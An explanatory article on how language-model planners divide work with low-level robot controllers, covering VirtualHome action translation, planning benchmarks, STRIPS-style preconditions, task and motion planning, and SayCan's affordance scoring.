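# Language-model planners and low-level robot controllers: how the work is divided

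## The levels between an instruction and a motor command

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue a prompt with an answer, code or a list of instructions. Roboticists have used these models as planners since 2022. A language-model planner takes a task in ordinary words, such as "bring me a cup", and breaks it into steps for a robot or simulated agent, such as "walk to kitchen" and "grab cup". These steps don't specify how to move. A low-level controller is the software that turns a step or a target position into motor commands, using sensor readings.

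Engineers had divided robot control into layers long before this. Usually the upper layers plan slowly over long periods, while the lower layers react quickly to local measurements. A language model fitted naturally at the top, but in 2022 it could not go any lower. Williams (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that other software had to turn a step like "pick up a rag" into movements, and that producing those movements was a bigger bottleneck for many real tasks than planning. The discussion below covers how far down a language model can usefully reach and what training it needs to get there.

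### One request, four levels

Suppose someone says "bring me a cup" to a robot with legs, an arm and cameras. Turning that instruction into motor commands takes four kinds of decision.

The first level is the task, where the planner decides which steps would satisfy the request and in what order: walk to the kitchen, find a cup, grab it, walk back, hand it over. Most of this takes only ordinary knowledge about households, such as that cups tend to be in kitchens, cupboards have doors, and people who ask for a cup want it brought to where they are sitting. Text contains many such facts, so a language model can write a plausible plan for a house it has no data about. One plan per request is enough unless the request changes or something goes wrong.

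Each named step in the plan, such as "grab cup", is a mid-level action. At this level, the system chooses the next action and the object to apply it to. General knowledge is no longer enough, because the choice depends on the state of the particular kitchen, such as whether a cup is in view or the gripper is already holding something. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that must open a fridge before it can grab the milk inside. The system chooses again whenever an action ends or fails, perhaps every few seconds while the robot is handling things and less often on a long walk.

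The instruction "grab cup" applies equally to a mug by the sink and a paper cup on a desk because it contains none of the numbers that an arm needs to move. Roboticists call the gripper or hand at the end of an arm its end effector. A target for the end effector consists of a position and an orientation, together known as a pose. In three-dimensional space a pose takes six numbers, and a seventh can specify how far the gripper should open. Grabbing the cup might take four such targets: a point just above the cup, a lower point with a finger on either side of it, the same point with the gripper closed, and a higher point to lift it to. To choose these targets, a system needs current camera images and joint readings that show where the cup is, what is around it and where the arm is.

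A target pose is still not a movement, since an arm has motors at its joints and none at its fingertips. Inverse kinematics is the calculation of joint angles that put the end effector at a given position and orientation. The simplest case is an arm that moves in a flat plane, with an upper link of length $a$, a forearm of length $b$ and a target at distance $d$ from the shoulder. The elbow must then bend away from straight by an angle $\theta$, where

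$$\cos\theta = \frac{d^2 - a^2 - b^2}{2ab}.$$

With links of 0.4 and 0.3 metres and a target half a metre straight ahead, the right-hand side is zero, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees and the shoulder turns about 37 degrees to compensate. The mirror image of that posture reaches the same point. An arm with seven joints usually has infinitely many solutions, because a pose fixes only six numbers. The software has to pick one that respects the joint limits and keeps the elbow from hitting the cupboard door. It then needs a path, which is a series of joint positions from the current posture to the chosen one.

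*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the motion level in two. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, receives three camera views and the measured state of a simulated robot's two arms, and returns a target pose for either gripper. Conventional motion-planning code then finds the joint path. In the version the team chose, the arm follows that path for at most 20 control steps, about 0.8 seconds, before the model receives new images, so each target covers up to 20 successive joint positions.

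Other systems update their targets at quite different rates. The largest version of RT-2, a Google model from 2023, issued one to three commands a second, according to Williams. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), a program that GPT-6 Astra had written beforehand sent the robot end-effector targets 30 times a second, so a high command rate does not imply that the language model itself is running that fast.

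The motor command is the lowest level. It specifies how hard each motor should push, or which angle it should hold, for about the next hundredth of a second. The controller needs joint angles, joint speeds and sometimes contact forces, but no information about objects such as cups. A common rule sets the torque in proportion to the gap between the planned and measured angles, then subtracts a term that grows with joint speed to keep the joint from overshooting.

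How fast this loop must run depends on the robot's body. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that real-time control of legged robots requires roughly 83 commands a second. Language models without extended reasoning answered 0.2 to 0.4 times a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. An arm bolted to a table can tolerate much slower control because it does not fall over between commands.

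Walking divides into levels in the same way as grasping. For "walk to kitchen", the numbers at the motion level can be speeds instead of gripper poses. The four-legged robot that Berman and colleagues used could take a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning speed, which a separate trained controller converted into leg movements.

Information also has to travel upward. In one of Wang and colleagues' episodes, the model commanded a gripper opening of 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, around a tube. The fingers stopped at 0.44, with about 25 newtons of force on each. The measured opening and forces, unlike the command, show whether the gripper has caught anything, and therefore whether "grab" has finished and the next mid-level action can start.

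The four levels are kinds of decision, and a single program may handle several of them. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) arranges systems by what they produce from a sentence, which may be a logical formula, Python code, the name of a predefined skill, an end-effector pose or a set of joint angles. A few research systems have produced motor torques from camera pixels. Most stop well above the level of torques, and in the survey's comparison low-level controllers carry out every system's output.

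### Policies, robot data and grounding

A policy is a rule, now usually a trained neural network, that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. It can be written as $a = \pi(o, \ell)$, where $o$ stands for the camera images and joint readings, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. The action may be at any level, such as a gripper pose, joint angles or torques. A skill is a policy for one mid-level action, with conditions for starting and stopping. One way to carry out "grab cup" is therefore to train a skill of that name and let the planner call it.

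Policies are usually trained on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, mostly with a person steering. The network learns to reproduce the recorded action when it gets the recorded observation. Google's RT-2 learned from about 130,000 demonstrations, according to Williams. Its developers took an existing vision-language model, which is a language model that accepts images as well as text, and trained it further on the robot recordings until it produced gripper positions and rotations. Further training of an existing model on data from a particular domain is called fine-tuning.

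"Zero-shot" describes the opposite, using a model on a task without training or worked examples for that task. The term is somewhat loose. Huang and colleagues used it in their title, although their prompts contained one worked plan for a different task.

The last term is grounding, which means tying words to things and actions in a particular environment. Cohen and colleagues trace the problem to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how symbols come to be connected to what an agent senses and does in the physical world. A simple kind of grounding, which needs no camera, ties "get me something to drink from" to "grab cup" in a list of commands that the environment accepts. Sensorimotor grounding goes further and ties "cup" to a patch of pixels and "grab" to a movement of the robot's arm towards that patch.

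### The assumption of January 2022

Huang, Abbeel, Deepak Pathak and Igor Mordatch tested only whether language models could break a task into a list of mid-level actions with no further training. They used VirtualHome, a simulated household that accepts verb-and-object commands. The simulator carried out any command whose preconditions held, so no one had to specify finger positions.

They acknowledged in the paper's limitations section that they were taking for granted a low-level controller able to carry out steps like "grab cup". They also wrote that they had not investigated whether language models were useful for sensorimotor grounding, "such as navigation and interaction mask prediction". They judged that "domain-specific data and fine-tuning are likely required" for it. An interaction mask marks the pixels in a camera image that belong to the object the agent is about to act on.

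Huang and colleagues imposed this restriction because they wanted to measure what the models already knew, and training on data from one environment would have made that harder to measure. They also gave the models no observations of the house and no feedback on how the plan was going, and compared the result to a person writing down a plan from imagination. One consequence was that a plan could refer to only one object of each kind, which ruled out a request like stacking two plates to the right of a cup.

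The judgement was sensible given the evidence at the time. GPT-3 and Codex, the main models in the study, worked only with text, so they could not locate a cup in an image. According to the paper, most earlier attempts to make agents follow instructions had used smaller language models that needed a lot of domain data to perform reasonably. Text is also a much better source for the upper levels than for the lower ones, because it often describes how to make breakfast but almost never gives the shoulder angle needed to reach the fridge.

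The paper's examples, finding a way through a house and marking an object in an image, are largely problems of perception. Closing a gripper on the object is left to a controller that the paper assumes, with no separate prediction about how anyone would build one. Evidence about navigation therefore bears directly on the 2022 judgement, while evidence about robot arms bears on it only if "sensorimotor grounding" includes movement. The phrase seems meant to include it, since "such as" introduces examples and the same passage mentions low-level behaviour.

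### Three claims in one judgement

The sentence about data and fine-tuning is unclear about which part of the system needs each. Readers can take at least three claims from it and the set-up around it, and a system can be a counterexample to one without contradicting the others.

The weakest claim is that robot data must enter the system somewhere. A text-only planner that calls a skill trained on demonstrations is consistent with this, because the data enters through the skill. If "robot data" includes the arm's link lengths and joint limits, which inverse kinematics requires, then hardly any working robot could violate the claim. It is more substantial if the term means recordings of robots in action, whether real or simulated, but it is still hard to refute with a commercial model. An outside team can vouch that it added no robot recordings of its own, but it generally cannot inspect everything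 the developer trained on.

A stronger claim is that the language model itself must be fine-tuned on robot data before it can do sensorimotor work. This is probably the more natural reading, since the preceding sentence in the paper is about what language models can do at the low level. It would lead one to build a system like RT-2. The claim is false if a general model, without fine-tuning, can identify the cup and direct the gripper to it well enough to complete tasks. A model that succeeds only occasionally in a paused simulator shows that fine-tuning is not strictly necessary, but a robot builder may still find it worthwhile.

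Huang and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that the work should be divided at named actions, with the language model choosing the actions and a controller carrying them out. This division comes from VirtualHome, where an agent can issue only verb-and-object commands, and from the assumption that a controller will accept those commands. Alternatively, the language model could choose gripper positions, leaving the controller only to reach them. RT-2 worked without named actions, but only after fine-tuning, so it left open whether a model without that training would do better with names or with positions.

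Systems from late 2026 suggest that the language model may not need fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' system, GPT-6 Astra chose gripper targets without any robot-specific training. The division between planner and controller may not need to fall at named actions either, since giving the same model named skills instead of plain gripper targets did not raise its score.

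## Turning free text into actions a controller accepts

A controller that carries out named actions accepts only the names on its list, but a language model can word the same step in dozens of ways. The 2022 study by Huang and colleagues deals mostly with this mismatch. They left the planning model unchanged and added a second, smaller language model to replace each step with the permitted action closest to it in meaning.

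### The simulated household and the two measures

VirtualHome represents a household activity as a program with one command per line. The program for "Relax on sofa" starts with walking to the living room and ends with watching the television. A command consists of one of 42 atomic actions, such as "walk", "open" or "pour", and usually one or two objects. Each object also has a number to distinguish it from others of the same kind, but Huang and colleagues let the simulator fill in the numbers. Pairing every action with every object it allows gives 47,522 possible commands. Language models handle ordinary English better than VirtualHome's notation, so the team wrote a template for each action and gave the models only the English version, such as "walk to living room".

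The tasks came from 2,821 entries that crowd workers had written for VirtualHome's developers. Each entry has a short task name, a description in words and a program that runs in the simulator. The entries cover 292 distinct tasks. Huang and colleagues randomly chose 88 for testing and kept the other 204 as a source of worked examples. In the main test, a model received only the task's name, which could be as vague as "Decorate it" or "Feed me".

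Executability is the percentage of plans that the simulator can run, averaged over the 88 tasks in seven simulated homes. A plan runs only if every line parses as a permitted command and each command's preconditions hold when the simulator reaches it. Because a plan that only moves from room to room could run without completing the task, the team also measured correctness. Ten crowd workers read the plans without knowing which method had produced them, and answered yes or no to whether the steps would complete the task. They did not watch the plans run in the simulator.

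As a cheaper substitute for human judges, the team also calculated how much of each plan appeared in the same order in a human-written program for the same task. Two people's programs for the same task never overlapped by more than 49%, so scores well below 100% are normal.

### How the translation works

In the baseline method, the prompt contains one fixed worked example and the name of the new task. The planning model writes several complete plans, and the method keeps the one with the highest average probability. Many steps in these plans, such as "I first walk to the bedroom", fit no template. Others name things the simulator lacks ("microwave the chocolate milk") or use the wrong verb ("open TV").

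The translation procedure handles one step at a time. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from phrases so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model was a version of RoBERTa with about 355 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest GPT-3.

1. Embed the new task's name and the names of the 204 example tasks. Put the closest example and its plan in the prompt, followed by the new task. For "Apply lotion", the closest example was "Shave".
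2. Sample one or more phrases from the planning model for the next step only. The team tried one and ten.
3. Embed each phrase and compare it with the stored embeddings of all 47,522 commands.
4. Score every command and pick the highest.
5. Add the winning command to the prompt in place of the original phrase, and go back to step 2.
6. Stop if the best score falls below a threshold $\epsilon$, if more than half of the sampled phrases are empty, or if the plan reaches a maximum length.

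The score of a permitted command $a$ is

$$s(a) = \max_{\hat a}\left[\frac{f(\hat a)\cdot f(a)}{\lVert f(\hat a)\rVert\,\lVert f(a)\rVert} + \beta\,P(\hat a)\right], \qquad P(\hat a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

Here $\hat a$ is a sampled phrase and $f$ turns a phrase into its embedding. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. $P(\hat a)$ is the average log probability the planning model gave to the phrase's $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words). Log probabilities are never positive, so this term lowers the score of phrases the planning model rated unlikely. The team set the weight $\beta$ to 0.3.

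Suppose the task is to watch a film, the plan so far ends with "find television", and the planning model generates "open TV" and "put the film on" as next steps. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Sampled phrase | $P(\hat a)$ | Permitted command | Cosine similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open TV | −0.4 | switch on television | 0.82 | 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70 |
| open TV | −0.4 | find television | 0.71 | 0.71 − 0.12 = 0.59 |
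| open TV | −0.4 | open freezer | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38 |
| put the film on | −1.0 | switch on television | 0.64 | 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34 |
| put the film on | −1.0 | put on shoes | 0.58 | 0.58 − 0.30 = 0.28 |

"Switch on television" has the highest score, 0.70, and the planning model continues from that command as if it had generated the command itself. The team tried thresholds of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. This plan would continue at a threshold of 0.4 but end there at 0.8, with the television still off.

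The formula doesn't include the state of the room, so "Switch on television" would get the same score if the television were already on. Translation therefore guarantees that a step is a permitted command, but not that its preconditions hold. It can only make that more likely, by keeping the plan close to sequences that people wrote for similar tasks.

### What translation gained and lost

The table gives the main results of Huang and colleagues. "Free text" means the baseline method.

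| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct | Overlap with human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, free text | 7.8% | 77.9% | 17.8% |
| GPT-3 175B, translated | 73.1% | 66.1% | 24.1% |
| Codex 12B, free text | 18.1% | 64.9% | 17.0% |
| Codex 12B, translated | 78.6% | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3 13B, free text | 25.9% | 49.4% | 13.4% |
| GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned | 66.1% | 64.9% | 34.1% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% | – |

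The judges preferred GPT-3's free-text plans to the human ones, but the people who wrote the human plans had to use an interface that allowed only VirtualHome's commands. GPT-3 had no such restriction, and a single step in free text can cover any number of commands. Its plan for "Wash dirty dishes" has five steps, and the third is "wash dishes". The human program uses 26 commands to fetch the sponge and soap and scrub the plates one at a time. So the 77.9% probably overstates how much of the planning GPT-3 did.

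High executability could also be misleading. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, reached 39%, mostly by repeating the worked example whatever the task was. The largest GPT-3 did this less often, but for "Walk to room" it copied word for word an example about reading a book. Its plan for "Vacuum" follows the same outline as that example: fetch the vacuum cleaner, find a chair, sit down and vacuum.

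Each part of the procedure contributed to the rise in executability. Removing action translation lowered it from 73% to 36% for GPT-3 175B and from 79% to 31% for Codex. Writing the whole plan before translating it gave 40% and 55%, respectively, and using a fixed example instead of the most similar one gave 61% and 51%. The 36% is still far above GPT-3's original 7.8%, so a well-chosen example and step-by-step prompting raised executability considerably even without translation. Four modern embedding models gave similar results, but a cruder method that averages the vectors of single words lowered executability to about 47%.

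Huang and colleagues traced the fall in correctness partly to the embedding model, which handled compound steps badly. "Brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" needs several commands, but the procedure can pick only one. Another cause was that VirtualHome lacks some of the actions and objects the tasks need. Plans also ended early when no action on the list was close enough to the sampled phrase for the score to reach the threshold. GPT-3's free-text plan for "Wash teeth" continues through applying toothpaste, brushing and rinsing, while the translated plan ends after switching on the tap and grabbing the toothbrush. Translation shortened GPT-3's plans from an average of 9.7 steps, the same as the human programs, to 7.4.

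Some translated plans went wrong in stranger ways. The plan for "Put on your shoes" is to find the shoes, turn to them, point at them and wash them. The plans for picking up toys and brushing teeth use the same four verbs, so an unhelpful worked example may be the cause.

The size of the fall is uncertain, because GPT-3 fell by 11.7 points and the standard errors across the ten judges were 6.4 and 8.4 points. Codex also fell, by 10 points, which makes a real loss more likely. The team then counted the executable plans that at least seven judges considered correct. Human-written programs met this standard 66% of the time, and every language model was well below that.

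Meeting both standards would still be little evidence that a physical robot could carry out a plan, because "grab cup" succeeded whenever its symbolic preconditions held, without a hand having to grasp anything. The models also received no observations of the house, so they could not adapt a plan to what was in it.

### What the fine-tuned model shows about domain data

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on programs for the 204 example tasks. Executability rose from 26% to 66%, and correctness from 49% to 65%. In the other models, translation raised executability but lowered correctness. Training on data from the environment was therefore very useful even for choosing named actions, although the study's main point was that models can do this without training. The fine-tuned model performed nearly as well as a translated model 13 times its size. The team did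 not report results for a translated version of the 13-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear which method would work better at equal size.

The translated systems also used domain data, but in the prompt and the scoring instead of the planning model's weights. They needed the full list of commands, and for each task they took a worked example from the same 204 tasks. When the team added the crowd workers' written descriptions to the prompt in another test, translated Codex reached a 32.9% overlap with human programs. This was close to the 34.0% that VirtualHome's developers had reported for a network trained from scratch on human-written programs, though the two figures probably come from different selections of tasks.

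The fine-tuning data consisted of lines such as "grab novel", with no images or movements, so it could only teach the model which commands VirtualHome accepts and in what order people use them. The results of this fine-tuning are therefore not evidence for or against the study's judgement that sensorimotor work would likely need domain data and fine-tuning.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

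Strong models no longer need a separate translation step. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models to turn 338 VirtualHome instructions directly into commands in the required format. Only 1% of plans from OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to parse, and another 2% named an action or object that did not exist. Some other models did worse, including Claude 3 Opus, which named nonexistent actions or objects in 17% of its plans.

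This test was easier than the 2022 test in that the models received a written description of the house and a formal statement of the goal. It was also stricter, because a program checked whether the goal conditions held after the last command. GPT-4o's plans ran to the end in 81% of cases and reached the goal in 72%. Mistral Large, the best of the 18 models on this task, scored 85% and 78%.

The most common fault was now a missing step, which made 15% of GPT-4o's plans fail. Models left out "stand up" when the character was sitting, or tried to take something from a closed container without opening it. Li and colleagues partly blame reporting bias, the tendency of people not to write down what their readers take for granted. When asked for the goal of "serve a meal", every model said the chicken should be on the table instead of on a plate.

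A 2025 competition used the same kind of test with new hidden tasks. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training, reached the goal on 68% of the VirtualHome tasks requiring a sequence of commands. The winning team reached 83% by fine-tuning open models on plans that the competition's checking program had approved. The runners-up reached 82% with no training. They had a language model read the checker's error logs and write general rules, such as opening a closed object before using it. They added these rules to the prompt and picked the best answer from several models.

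Both teams gave their systems information about the simulator, one through fine-tuning and the other in the prompt. The choice made little difference in VirtualHome, but in BEHAVIOR, the competition's other simulator, the team that used fine-tuning scored 98% and the other 85%. Bao and colleagues conclude that the best general models have the necessary knowledge but do not reliably follow the simulator's constraints.

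Small models still struggle with the basic task. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested two models with 7 billion parameters each on the 338 instructions, and their success rates were 14% and 32%. Sampling five answers, discarding the malformed ones and taking a vote among the rest raised these rates to 33% and 36%.

The short household tasks are now too easy to be informative about larger models. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found that every strong planning method completed the goal on 52% of cases in a standard set of 75 tasks from another simulator. Longer plans are much harder. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) asked six models for cooking plans in VirtualHome's format, for recipes averaging about 27 actions, and checked the plans against a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote only 17% of its plans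 without an error, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of the faulty plans broke a precondition. 74% of GPT-5.4's plans and 85% of Claude Opus 4.6's had at least one such failure. Typical errors were grabbing an egg while holding a bowl, or opening a fridge that was already open. Only a small share of errors involved invented objects. Some of the precondition failures occurred because the simulated robot can hold only one thing at a time, while recipes assume a cook with two hands.

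Plan length also explains part of the difference from earlier scores. If 26% of 27-step plans contain no broken precondition, and errors at different steps are independent, then about 95% of individual steps have their preconditions met. At that rate, 63% of nine-step plans would pass. GPT-4o scored 81% on VirtualHome plans of about that length, so the kitchen must be harder in other ways too.

In a revised prompt, Lu and colleagues told the models to predict what each action would change before committing to it, and to revise the action if they predicted a problem. The share of error-free plans rose considerably, to 54% for GPT-5.4 and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models had no feedback from the kitchen in this test, so at least some of the earlier errors came from failing to keep track of the state rather than from missing knowledge.

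A plan can also run to the end and still be wrong. More than half of GPT-5.4's original cooking plans contained an error that broke no precondition, such as cutting vegetables on a board that had just held raw chicken, or leaving the stove on. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) reports a similar problem in plans for service robots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an 81% success rate with the simpler of two prompting methods, but the test checked mainly the plans' format, and a manual review showed that many of the plans that passed left out required intermediate steps.

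Newer tests also give the planner camera images. *CausGround* (2026) adapts VirtualHome in this way, with 75 tasks that take 3 to 22 actions each. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten models on 157 planning tasks, some in text and some with images. Only eight tasks were solved by every model, and seven of those came from the symbolic version of VirtualHome. OpenAI's Astra scored highest, with 80% overall and 67% on the 63 tasks outside VirtualHome and a text-based science simulator.

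Matching words to the environment is still a problem in these tests, though a subtler one. In one task, a DeepSeek model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in "Bathtub". The command was valid and the simulator carried it out, but the goal required "BathtubBasin", a separate object inside the tub. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then detected that the goal was incomplete and moved the soap.

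In eight other tasks, ten models had to make a simulated body sit down, and none succeeded. In five of these tasks, Astra got within 20 centimetres of the target and issued a "sit" command, but the body did not end up seated. This failure can't happen in VirtualHome, where a valid symbolic command always works.

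## Checking that an action is possible and safe now

In VirtualHome, "grab cup" succeeds whenever a few listed conditions are true. On a physical robot, the planner should call the action only in certain situations, and in those situations the controller should usually finish with a cup in the gripper. Some part of the system must therefore detect whether the current situation is suitable.

### Skills as options

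The standard formal definition of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined an option as three things:

$$o = (I, \pi, \beta).$$

$I$ is the set of states in which the option may start, $\pi$ is the policy it follows, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops in state $s$. A state is the whole physical situation, including the positions of the arm and everything near it. For "grab cup", $I$ might contain every state in which the gripper is empty and a cup stands upright within 70 centimetres of the shoulder. The policy moves the arm, and $\beta$ becomes 1 when the fingers have closed on something and lifted it, or when ten seconds have passed.

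An option can therefore stop because it succeeded or because it ran out of time, and $\beta$ does not indicate which. Planning requires predicting what will be true after an action, so planning systems also describe each action's effects.

### Preconditions, effects and a cup behind a jar

Robot planners have used such descriptions since Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s to move between rooms and push boxes. Its planning program, STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, gave each action a list of preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. An entry for grabbing a cup might look like this:

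| Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| robot at cupboard, cupboard open, cup in cupboard, gripper empty | gripper holds cup | gripper empty, cup in cupboard |

STRIPS assumes that an action changes only what its description lists, so it can search for a sequence in which each action's preconditions hold when that action is due. VirtualHome checks plans in much the same way.

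Suppose a large jar stands in front of the cup. All four preconditions are still true, so the step passes the symbolic check, but the gripper can't reach the cup without hitting the jar. Adding the precondition "nothing blocks the cup" helps only if the system can determine whether it is true. To do that, the system has to account for the shapes of the jar and the gripper, the arm's posture and the side from which the robot approaches.

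Task and motion planning deals with both problems together. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe it as sequencing tasks to solve a high-level problem while ensuring that a particular robot body can carry them out. One common procedure goes as follows:

1. A task planner finds a sequence that works in symbols, such as "open cupboard, grab cup".
2. For each step, the program proposes geometric details, such as a place to stand, a grasp and an arm posture.
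3. A motion planner looks for a path that hits nothing.
4. If it finds no path, the program identifies the object in the way and adds a fact, such as "jar blocks cup".
5. The task planner searches again with the new fact, and this time the plan moves the jar to the counter first.

Checking that a plan is physically possible can be slow, because a plan with four steps and ten geometric choices per step has 10,000 combinations. It also requires a three-dimensional model of everything near the arm. Many motion planners try random postures, so failing to find a path in the time allowed doesn't prove that none exists. An engineer also has to write down the actions and constraints beforehand, which is a lot of work for a robot that operates in a household.

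### Why the skills determine the symbols

An engineer who writes these lists has to decide which facts to include. George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez showed in 2018 that the robot's skills determine the answer. Let $Z_0$ be the set of states the robot might be in at the start, and $Z_k$ the set it might be in after the first $k$ skills of a plan. The plan is certain to run if

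$$Z_{k-1} \subseteq I_k \quad \text{for every step } k,$$

that is, if every state the robot might have reached is one in which the next skill may start. To check this, a planner needs symbols for the states in which each skill can start and for the states it can lead to. Konidaris and colleagues proved that these symbols are both necessary and sufficient for evaluating plans made from the given skills.

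If a robot can lift a mug only by its handle, its planner needs a symbol for "handle faces the robot", though it may not need one if the robot has a suction gripper. If the skill for grabbing a cup also pushes jars aside, the planner doesn't need a symbol for "jar blocks cup".

A language-model planner takes its symbols from English, which wasn't designed for a particular gripper. "The cup is in the cupboard" can be true whether or not the robot can grab the cup, so the planner's words may leave out the distinction the skill depends on. Konidaris and colleagues also developed a probabilistic version, which gives the probability that a skill can run instead of a yes-or-no answer. The best-known early system for connecting a language model to robot skills used a similar number.

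### SayCan multiplies usefulness by the chance of success

Google's SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues published in April 2022, gave the language model a fixed menu of skills. It used the model to score the items on that menu instead of letting it write freely. For an instruction $i$ and a skill with the description $\ell_\pi$, the model supplies $p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$, its probability for that description as the next step. A second function supplies $p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$, the estimated probability that the robot will complete the skill from its present state $s$. This second number is the skill's affordance. SayCan runs the skill with the largest product:

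$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i).$$

It then adds the chosen description to the prompt, scores all the skills again from the new state, and repeats this until it chooses "done". The multiplication assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

Suppose someone asks for a cup and the robot is still in the hall. The scores below are invented.

| Skill | Language score | Affordance | Product |
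|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the cup | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| find a cup | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| put down the cup | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

"Pick up the cup" has the highest language score and is what the person wants, but the robot can't do it in the hall. "Find a cup" has the highest product of language score and affordance, so the robot chooses that skill. Once the robot stands in front of a cup, the affordance of picking it up might rise to 0.8, and that skill would then have the highest product.

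The affordance for picking things up came from reinforcement learning in simulation. The reward was 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 otherwise. With no discount for time, the expected reward of a skill is its probability of success, so a network that learns to predict reward from camera images can serve as an affordance function. Ahn and colleagues had to rescale the network's output, treating raw values of 0.2 and below as impossible and 0.5 and above as certain, so the result was more a useful score than a true probability. The estimate was also for a different policy from the one that moved the arm. Policies trained on demonstrations did the picking because they succeeded more often.

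The other affordances were much simpler. The team assumed that putting something down was always possible and relied on the language model to suggest it only after the robot had picked something up. For "go to" skills, they knew the objects' locations in advance and based the affordance on distance, with a scale of 100 metres, so the value can hardly have varied within a kitchen. "Done" always got 0.1, so that the robot would stop if nothing else looked feasible.

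SayCan was tested on 101 instructions with a one-armed wheeled robot, first in a mock office kitchen and then in a real one. It used PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Three people rated each attempt, and two had to agree that it succeeded. In the mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried out the instruction 74% of the time. In the real kitchen, planning success fell slightly, to 81%, and execution success fell to 60%. If every successful execution also had a correct plan, the robot completed 88% of its correct plans in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one. The robot had learned its skills in the mock kitchen, so it makes sense that the move affected execution more than planning.

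The table shows the planning rates in the mock kitchen when the team removed the affordances. "Translation" is roughly the method of the January 2022 study, applied to steps that PaLM wrote freely.

| Instructions | Number | SayCan | Language score only | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |
| Depending on the robot's current state | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Plainly worded | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
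| Requiring many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |

As expected, affordances helped most on instructions such as "put the coke on the counter", when the robot might already be holding the can. They raised success on these from 18% to 64%, but there were only 11 such instructions, so the gain was from two successes to seven. Affordances made no difference on plainly worded instructions. Overall, planning success rose from 67% to 84%, which is better described as roughly halving the failures than by Ahn and colleagues' claim that grounding "nearly doubles the performance".

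The language model caused 65% of the remaining errors and the affordances caused 35%. On the longest tasks, PaLM often ended the plan too early, for example after fetching one of two objects. In 21 requests involving drawers, by contrast, the plan was always right, but the robot completed only 33% of the requests.

SayCan would still have difficulty with the cup behind the jar. A well-trained affordance function might give "pick up the cup" a low score, but the score doesn't include a reason, so the language model has no information that the jar is in the way. "Pick up the jar" would probably get a low language score, since nobody asked for a jar. SayCan evaluates only the next step and might choose "done". Task and motion planning can find the step that removes the jar, but someone has to supply the geometry first.

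SayCan fits the weakest reading of the 2022 judgement, since robot data was used to train the skills and affordances but not PaLM. The demonstration policies were trained on 68,000 recordings that people made with ten robots over 11 months, and on 12,000 successful attempts by the robots themselves. PaLM received no images and chose no movements, so the system provides no evidence about whether a language model could do sensorimotor work without fine-tuning.

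### Checking the words of a command as the model writes them

SayCan has to score every item on its menu. With 100 objects and 100 places to put them, the menu for a single kind of pick-and-place command would have 10,000 items. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, avoid the menu by applying the product to each token as the language model generates a command:

$$w_n = \arg\max_{w}\; p_{\text{LLM}}(w \mid w_{1:n-1}, \ell)\; p_G(w_{1:n-1}, w \mid s).$$

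Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $w_{1:n-1}$ is the command so far, and $p_G$ is a grounding function that scores a partial command against the state $s$. Suppose the command so far is "pick up the". The language model gives "red" a probability of 0.7 and "blue" 0.2, but the red block has another block on top of it, so the grounding function scores "red" 0.05 and "blue" 0.9. The products are 0.035 and 0.18, so the command continues with "blue". When the command is complete, a separately trained policy carries it out.

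The grounding function has to score unfinished commands. "Pick up" should score well if the robot can lift any object, and the score should depend on a particular object only once the command names it. Several grounding functions, such as one for affordances, one for a user's preferences and one for safety, can be combined by multiplying their scores. The team suggests hand-written rules for constraints that must be strict.

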